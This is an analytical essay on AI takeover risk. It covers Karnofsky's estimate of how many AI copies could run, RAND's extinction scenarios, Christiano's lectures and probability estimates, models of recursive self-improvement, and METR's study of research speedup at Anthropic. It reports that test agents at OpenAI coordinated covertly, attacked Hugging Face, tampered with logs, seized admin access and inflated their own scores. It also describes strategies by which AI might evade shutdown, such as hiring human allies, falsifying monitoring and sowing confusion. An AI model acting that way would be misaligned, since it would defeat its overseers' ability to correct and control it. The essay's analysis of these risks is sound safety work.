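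Experiments and factories are a more serious limit. Thought can't replace every test of a new material or machine, and building weapons or robots takes mines, machine tools, electricity and time, whoever designs them. If solving each problem requires a fixed wait for a result, thinking faster soon stops helping. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asks the alignment researcher about this limit. Christiano, who helped invent the technique that made chatbots usable and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects a superintelligence to learn well from experience once it is out in the world.

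This is a prediction, and nobody can test it until such a system exists. But a system could get around the factory problem without scientific genius by using existing factories and the people who work in them, just as dictators rely on other people's labor.

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. This challenges Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, which suggests that humans dominate because each human is cleverer than each gorilla. Grace argues that human power comes from the knowledge people share and pass on, and from the organisations that use it. A lone human without tools or anyone else's knowledge is no great threat to a gorilla. If Grace is right, a system that surpasses one human is still far from surpassing humanity, because it would be competing with eight billion people who have armies, archives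 and AI tools of their own.

This is a good objection to the idea that a single isolated genius could gain power, and it sets a much higher bar for Bostrom's argument. But developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, so these systems start with more of our accumulated knowledge than any one person ever acquires. And if human power comes from many minds that share what they know, then Grace's argument is also a reason to worry about an AI system that runs as a million copies, because copies that can send each other whatever they learn seem well placed to gain power in the same way.

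### A larger population

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell before turning to AI risk, made the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that are no cleverer than people and can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He sets motive aside by stipulating that, for some odd reason, the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether they could succeed in literally killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of us.

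His arithmetic depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Adapting a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained the system could spend the same amount of computation again on running copies:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

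10¹⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 300 million years of work

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He regards this as only the start, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had, until there were billions of them.

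He assumed that the system would arrive around 2036 and noted that a later date would make the numbers larger. An earlier date makes them smaller, so it is worth redoing the sum with hardware from 2026, such as the 400,000 Nvidia processors that Jensen Huang mentioned in September. Assume that each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a round figure for chips of that generation, and that a developer trains a model on all of them for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

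400,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations

(3.5 × 10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁴) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 million years of work

| | Karnofsky's example (around 2036) | 400,000 processors (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train the model | 10³⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Copies the training computation could run for a year | About 300 million | About 1.1 million |
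| Share of the world's 5 billion people of working age | About 6 per cent | About 0.02 per cent |

The developer could keep the processors running after the first 100 days' worth of computation. In that case, 4 million copies could work at once, which is about twice the size of the American armed forces rather than a hundred times.

The 10¹⁴ is the weakest number in both columns. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter (the adjustable numbers it uses in a given step) for each fragment of text it produces. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 50 fragments per second would need 2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure Karnofsky assumed. A model with a tenth as many active parameters would allow 40 million copies. Since copies can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, these would do the work of nearly 170 million full-time employees,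 but only if the smaller model is still as good as a skilled person at most of what skilled people do.

The first human-level systems would probably not rival humanity in number if they ran on 2026 hardware. They would have to double about ten times to get from 4 million to the size of the world's workforce. This is only slightly reassuring, because armies far smaller than 4 million have overthrown governments many times.

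Unlike a country of 4 million people, however, 4 million copies own no land, farms, weapons or anything else. They run on computing time that a company meant to use or sell, and the company can switch them off. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for them but thinks they would find a way round it. While they were weak, they would mostly behave themselves and let people multiply them for profit, but they would also try to obtain property where they were safe from shutdown. They might use money, threats or promises to get human allies to rent servers for them, or falsify what a company sees so that its machines appear to be doing ordinary work. From such a "headquarters" they could earn money, buy more computers and develop military technology, and the authorities might see only a lawful business that used a lot of electricity.

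Karnofsky argues that running very few copies of an AI system would not remove the danger. The world would still be full of computers for rent, so a single system that escaped could multiply with little competition for the hardware. He compares this to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", an image he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

The AI systems of different companies and governments might also hold each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if they coordinate against us, because the balance that matters is then between their combined strength and ours. But he assumes that they coordinate without arguing for it. Systems that rival companies trained for different purposes have no obvious reason to prefer each other's victory to ours, and one that exposed a plot might benefit from doing so. Coordination is more plausible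 among a million copies of the same model, which presumably have much the same dispositions. Their similarity would also help the defenders, since a method that catches one copy plotting has a good chance of catching the rest.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

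### Killing everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the most extreme outcome on Karnofsky's list. They asked whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis using three scenarios.

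The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess, there would be too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the resulting fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team did consider an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Very high lethality would not be enough, since a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find a way to reach them. The third scenario was deliberate warming of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, but much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle, if an AI system could have them produced on an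 industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction by AI would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that they couldn't rule it out. They found four things that an AI system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
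- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it, because finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed.

If any of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The study is a useful corrective to the assumption that a clever machine could easily cause human extinction. It is less informative about takeover, which is much easier to achieve. An AI could rule a population without hunting down its last members, and it could leave people to run the power stations, which removes the fourth requirement. An earlier takeover could also make extinction easier. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, one contributor points out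 that whoever already controls a population can turn part of it against the rest, as many genocides have shown, and is in no hurry. RAND's scenarios are hard partly because humanity is still free to resist and hide. After a takeover it might not be, so the study's reassurance holds only as long as humans keep control.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some of these questions stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI tested, in a supposedly sealed environment, how well its new models could break into computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 *agents* (AI systems carrying out tasks on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code.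 According to METR, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gives Christiano's account of the events. The agents found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, but that they would lose marks if the evaluators caught them, so they became interested in the scoring. In less than a week they had effectively taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that they had also tampered with logs and obtained administrator access to the system that ran the test.

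Karnofsky had to assume that AIs would coordinate. Here hundreds of agents coordinated even though no developer had asked them to and their isolation should have made it impossible. They also used a little access to gain much more, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but without being superintelligent. However, some 500 agents did not join the attack, so having the same developer does not guarantee that agents will act together. The attacking agents also captured only computers and accounts on them, which their training had best prepared them to capture.

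The agents were still a long way from a takeover. In his introduction to the published lectures of Christiano and Wiblin, Rob Wiblin writes that the break-in followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt, with two main escalations missing: the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. One could add that a takeover would have required servers, money or human allies beyond OpenAI's reach, since the company moved to contain the agents once it realised that they were the likely attackers.

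Christiano imagines the same kind of failure occurring with the AI systems of 2028, which might treat human interference as the main threat to their scores. They might take control of the company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each gain making the next one easier. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's worries, calls this self-reinforcing growth in power a crux and suspects that many people don't believe in it. He adds that it might stop if the system obtained its reward and lost interest, if it decided that going further was too risky, or if people noticed in time.

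The July evidence can't settle this. An agent that only wants a high score on one test has little use for a government. But if it also wants to keep the score, anyone who can correct the score is a threat, and a sufficiently capable agent might look for a permanent way to remove that threat. How far it went would depend on how lasting and broad its goal was, so the lack of ambition matters more than the lack of servers, which are easy to rent.

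### Overpowering governments

In the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano described how AI systems might defeat a state. The first lecture covered why AI systems might attempt this, and the second covered why they might succeed. The kind of takeover he has in mind would leave you, him or Donald Trump with as little hope of stopping the AI systems as one person has of stopping the American military.

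His argument combines superior ability with greater numbers. He said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. The means he has in mind are cyberattacks, manipulation campaigns, new weapons, and control of robots and other infrastructure (BetaKit, 2026). The July break-in is evidence for cyberattacks but has no bearing on weapons and robots, where AI systems would still need experiments and factories.

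The most interesting part of the second lecture is its discussion of the off switch, which answers Narayanan and Kapoor on their own terms. A government's power depends on people agreeing about what is happening and following orders. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's argument that an AI system could attack both conditions. It could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic steps to shut the system down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether AI had caused the crisis or whether officials or technology companies were abusing AI. Christiano also points out that anyone who gives up AI has to worry about the people, companies and countries that don't.

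An AI system could more plausibly prevent its shutdown by dividing people than by using a robot army, since governments have often fallen because soldiers and officials stopped obeying them. The system would also need less power, because keeping enough people arguing could prevent a shutdown without control of the state. But confusion is unreliable, and frightened governments sometimes act before the argument is settled. A system with few allies would be taking a large risk by starting a crisis that might end with soldiers at the data centre.

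Christiano has given several probabilities in answer to different questions. He gave two in September, in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The others come from the first lecture and his November interview with Patel.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4 per cent |
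| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15 per cent |
| November | Takeover | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November | Takeover within one year | None given | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November | Takeover within one year | No precautions that slow developers significantly | Significantly more than 10 per cent |
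| November | Superintelligence within one year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

Reports of his estimates can easily omit the conditions he attached to them. El Diario de Sonora reported the coin flip as his estimate for the coming years, although he had tied it to the fastest possible development and said he hoped the real probability was much lower. He told the audience that he had no quantitative model and no class of similar events to draw on, so "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". In September he had warned that his estimates were neither precise nor stable, and his one-year figure then rose from 4 to about 10 per cent in two months, largely because of new evidence about the pace of AI research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he also stressed he was speaking as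 a private citizen.

The figures are more useful for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk. Christiano estimates that, if developers don't slow down, the chance of superintelligence within the year is about a third and the chance of a takeover is well over 10 per cent. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these estimates imply that the chance of humans losing control, given superintelligence, is more than 30 per cent. Someone could accept 30 per cent for that step but give superintelligence only a 1 per cent chance of arriving within the year, which would make the risk of a takeover 0.3 per cent.

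## How fast abilities grow and how much time that leaves

Christiano's estimates give a probability for an event and a date, but they don't describe how AI will progress before then. Suppose two people expect AI that could overpower a government to arrive in 2036. One expects steady improvement until then, while the other expects little change until late 2035 and then an enormous improvement within months. Slack is the same on both forecasts, because it counts only the time until the capability arrives. But people would have ten years to study increasingly dangerous systems if the first forecast is right, and almost none if the second is.

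An example with invented numbers shows how much the speed of growth matters. Suppose AI systems first misbehave in ways that researchers can catch and study when they are six doublings of ability short of being able to take over, and that it takes four months to find a failure, work out its cause and test a repair. If ability doubles every six months, researchers have three years, enough for nine such rounds. If it doubles every month, they have six months and can finish only one. A parliament that takes 18 months to pass a law could pass two before takeover became possible in the first case, and none in the second.

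*Takeoff* is the term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. Whether it would last decades or months depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### When AI does the research

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to improvement without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest sense, in which a system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It plainly has in the broad sense, since AI systems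 are doing research that produces more capable AI systems, and the dispute is about how strong the feedback is.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that *effective compute* for AI grows about tenfold a year. This measure treats a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to ten.

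The first two factors depend on chip factories, power stations and investors, which even a very capable AI can't speed up much. The third is software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that software improvements since 2019 have cut the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Human researchers produced most of that gain. If AI systems take over the work, better algorithms will make them more capable or let more of them run on the same chips, so they will find the next improvements sooner. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

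Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two forces in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. If r is 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as good. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that nobody adds any hardware:

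1. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it.
2. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel and every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2 the ratio is 0.89, so each doubling is about 11 per cent shorter than the last. At r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each doubling is about 35 per cent longer. Even small differences compound quickly over successive doublings. The table covers ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement in the software, and assumes that the first takes six months.

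| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2 days | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 0.4 | 183% longer | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |

The highest and lowest values in the table come from the literature. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up with Tom Houlden later in 2025, Davidson took r to lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 as the middle value. If r is spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58 per cent. The best-known attempt to measure r therefore makes an explosion only slightly more likely than a fizzle. Its data also come mostly from fields such as computer vision, where researchers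 had more and faster hardware every year, so they don't directly show how research would go if the hardware stood still.

The formula can't hold indefinitely. At r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many would fit into about four and a half years. Genewein and colleagues consider sustained growth of this kind, called hyperbolic growth, a strong assumption, because something in finite systems normally slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-curve. They don't know when growth would slow. A slowdown after two doublings would leave software only four times as efficient, a minor gain in the history of computing, while a slowdown after ten would come too late to prevent a thousandfold gain. Even a thousandfold gain in efficiency needn't mean a comparable gain in ability. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the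 last, tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces only one step a year.

A slowdown at the frontier would not stop existing abilities from spreading. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, even if investment in hardware grows more slowly. At that rate, a job that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. A dangerous ability that only a rich company can afford in 2026 could be affordable to a criminal gang by 2032, whatever the value of r.

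### What could slow the loop

Good thought that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree. Their model uses *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or hardware, if

ε(self) + ε(core) > 1

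The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones. It is below 1 in every industry economists have studied, from agriculture to semiconductors, and in historical studies of software, including Eth and Davidson's. The second term is the loop through AI, which is the effect of better algorithms on a model's capability multiplied by the effect of that capability on the pace of finding better algorithms.

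The two cases above fit this inequality. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, ε(self) equals 1 − 1/r, and if AI does all the research on fixed hardware, ε(core) equals 1. At r = 1.2 the sum is 0.17 + 1 = 1.17, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7 it is −0.43 + 1 = 0.57, so progress slows down. The acceleration in the first case is fragile, because if some bottleneck weakens the core loop by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, the sum falls to 0.97 and progress slows down.

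Several things could limit how much AI agents speed up AI research. The agents might be unable to do some part of the work, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and would then have to wait for people. They might also lack good data, or chips to run on. Many writers worry most about experiments. A new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one, which occupies many chips for weeks. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use it.

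In economists' terms, research labour and computing power may be *substitutes*, meaning researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments better, or *complements*, meaning extra researchers add little without extra chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements when they allowed for frontier experiments growing along with the largest models. The same data thus support either an intelligence explosion or a compute bottleneck, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

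Some research also gives faster feedback than other research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham points out that agents can cheaply try thousands of variations in how to prompt a model or connect it to tools. Improving the first and largest stage of training is harder, because testing whether a change will work at full scale is slow and expensive. The same difference exists outside AI research. An AI system can find out within seconds whether its code runs, but a new drug or school curriculum may take years to show its effects, and the data a system would need to get better at such things don't exist until those effects appear.

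Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the *broad* ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop could improve narrow capabilities very quickly while barely improving the rest. How reassuring this is depends on which abilities a takeover would need. An AI system could become extremely good at breaking into computers, where feedback is quick and clear, while remaining mediocre at political strategy, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

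### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the strength of the loop from what the AI companies chose to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first study to draw on extensive access to one company's internal data. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. The staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few of their requests.

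METR's main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

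The estimate is less certain than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

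METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR was very uncertain about this number too. On the simplest reading, a company now moving at twice its old speed would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

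Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before, The Indian Express reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. Even if the employees are right about themselves, the company could be only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster but does not speed up the rest, such as waiting for training runs. All the work then takes 0.55 ÷ 12 + 0.45, or about 0.5, of the original time. If AI did its share instantly, the company would still be only 2.2 times as fast unless it also sped up the other 45 per cent.

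METR looked for such obstacles and found no evidence that algorithms, compute, experiments or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also concluded, as quoted by Scripps News, that AI at Anthropic could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although the company's researchers described signs that this might soon change.

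Nobody outside can check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. His argument describes a real dilemma, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. METR itself says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

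The study also shows how far public knowledge can fall behind. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that it allowed for a figure as high as 1.97. If research moves twice as fast as before, a three-month delay in reporting hides as much progress as a six-month delay once did.

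### Faster, but is it self-sustaining?

An AI company can double its pace of progress without setting off an intelligence explosion. Better tools might raise the pace only once, or diminishing returns might gradually bring it back down. Showing that the feedback loop sustains itself would require seeing progress accelerate while staff and compute stayed constant. METR found that training compute had not begun to grow faster than before. That is a weaker condition, because compute was already growing quickly.

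Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, in September 2026, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. If these gains compound, ten more points would make research 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to be four times as productive.

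The authors see evidence that the 9 per cent is rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. In July, two of them had called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Its main weakness is that it relies on self-reported productivity, the kind of evidence METR trusted least at Anthropic. People often overrate how much a tool helps them, so the true return could be well below 9 per cent. The two studies are also less independent than they look, because Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.

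The technologist and author Ramez Naam was more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were transforming AI research, one would expect its scores on such tasks to climb steeply. Naam wrote before METR's study, which had data on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Anthropic's own estimate, from a published system card, was 1.7, and METR's rose to 1.9 when it added newer internal models.

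Still, internal models can't fully answer Naam's point, which concerns something different from METR's. METR measured progress on tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at those tasks but hardly at all at choosing a good research question, which often determines whether a project succeeds. In that case the loop would be strong in narrow capabilities and weak in broad ones, as Cunningham and colleagues think possible. Unsupervised work on open-ended research is therefore a better guide to whether an explosion is coming than benchmark scores are.

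An earlier acceleration is a reason not to read too much into any single one. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the change on its index to April 2024, when the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster. People inventing a new method would explain this without any feedback loop. But METR found a doubling on top of that acceleration, because it counted the first 18 months after the change as part of Anthropic's old rate. The arrival of reasoning models can't easily explain that doubling.

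On the evidence available in November 2026, AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially at one leading company, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. This is reason to doubt very long forecasts, but it falls well short of justifying Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. That estimate presumably requires the feedback loop between AI and AI research to get stronger very soon.

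### How the expected speed changes the plan

OpenAI's approach to safety depends on how fast it expects abilities to grow. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, it explains that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems would jump from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each more useful than the last, so developers can release one system, see what goes wrong and use the lessons to make the next one safe.

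MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks for its author and not for the institute, objects that OpenAI has confused *continuous* with *slow*. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend extrapolated from past data, and a smooth trend can still be terrifying. OpenAI predicts on the same page that within a few years AI will start to make the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. If centuries of change happened within a few years, following the predicted trend would not make them manageable.

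The objection is correct, and the arithmetic of r illustrates it. At r = 1.2, each doubling is only 11 per cent shorter than the last, so there is no sudden jump, but if the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes two. OpenAI's method depends on two conditions rather than on continuity itself. Each system has to resemble the next closely enough for its failures to be instructive, which limits the size of the steps, and the developer has to understand those failures before the next system arrives, which limits how often the steps can come. A developer that releases a slightly better model every week meets the first condition but may fail the second completely.

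OpenAI also hopes to use increasingly intelligent AI to align superintelligence, an approach it admits is unproven. The MIRI piece responds that a system able to solve alignment may also be able to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart the two thresholds are, or whether they differ at all. The speed of progress matters even if the gap is comfortable. Suppose systems become useful for alignment research two doublings before they become able to take over. At six months per doubling, researchers have a year of expert help from systems still too weak to take over. At one month per doubling, they have two months, and they will need part of that time to find out whether the help is any good.

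Buck Shlegeris, of the safety research group Redwood Research, argued in his 2022 essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* that the best way to reduce the risk depends on how fast AI takes off. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes enormously important to the world before AGI exists. Companies, governments and thousands of researchers who had never worried about AI will then be working on its problems, with plenty of money and with systems much like the dangerous ones to experiment on. People who are already worried do the most good by preparing what the newcomers will need and can't produce quickly. In a fast takeoff, the dangerous systems arrive while most people still think of AI as a minor matter, so the few who worried early have to do nearly all the work in advance, without realistic systems to test it on.

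The world of 2026 looks much more like the slow case. Presidents argue about AI, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and researchers can study real break-ins by AI agents. Plans that assumed hardly anyone would notice in time need revising. But the slow case could still turn into the fast one if r is above 1 and AI takes over most of the research. Progress could then become too fast for most of the people who had noticed it to help.

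Newcomers in that final stretch would be useful only if they already had access to the systems and knew what to look for. METR had both, along with years of experience testing models, and still needed 11 weeks to reach conclusions it was very uncertain about. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models around the same time, one in August or September and the other in September or October. An evaluator starting from nothing in August would probably have spent those weeks negotiating for access to models that were already out of date.

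## When the assumption makes alignment research urgent

Engineers usually make a machine safe by building it, watching what goes wrong and repairing it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this "observe and mitigate" and recommend it for most risks from AI. They work at Google DeepMind, and they worry that premature precautions often backfire. Airline deregulation, they point out, brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. Alignment research therefore has to run ahead of the technology only if something about the assumed system would stop people from learning as they go. Three questions help to decide whether it would:

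1. Can people check the system's work?
2. Can they recover from its failures?
3. Do lessons from weaker systems carry over to it?

People can correct their mistakes in aligning an AGI if they can check its work, recover from a bad result, or find the same fault in a weaker system. Checking the work lets them catch a bad result before anyone acts on it. If they can only recover, the first bad result does some damage but shows them what to fix. If they couldn't recover but weaker systems fail in the same way, they can repair the fault in a weaker system first. An alignment method has to work the first time, on a system unlike any its inventors have tested, only if none of these is possible. Physicists on the Manhattan Project were in roughly this position when they worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule it out by calculation because nobody would have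 survived to learn from a failed test.

How hard it is to check an AI system's work depends on what one assumes the system can do. Checking gets harder as the system's skill rises above that of its supervisors. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The speed and number of AI agents matter too, since a thousand agents can write more in a day than a company's staff can read.

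Recovery depends on how much power the system could gain. Carlsmith contrasts a misaligned AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the clean-up. He thinks humans might still contain a series of increasingly serious failures, in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure. Each failure could lead to recalls, laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to rely less on nuclear power. But AI abilities might grow too fast for these responses to work, or companies that adopt an expensive repair might fall behind those that don't. A system with long-term goals might also wait to act, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario, even until long after its release.

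That last possibility also affects the third question, because a weak system's good record is then little evidence of what it would do if it could get away with more.

### Checking and learning in 2026

The most capable systems of 2026 already give some reason to answer no. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because a system has to apply the values it learned in training to situations increasingly unlike those it met there. He distinguishes *goal alignment*, whether a system tries to do what someone asked, from *value alignment*, whether it acts on good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. A system also has to keep those principles when it believes nobody is supervising it.

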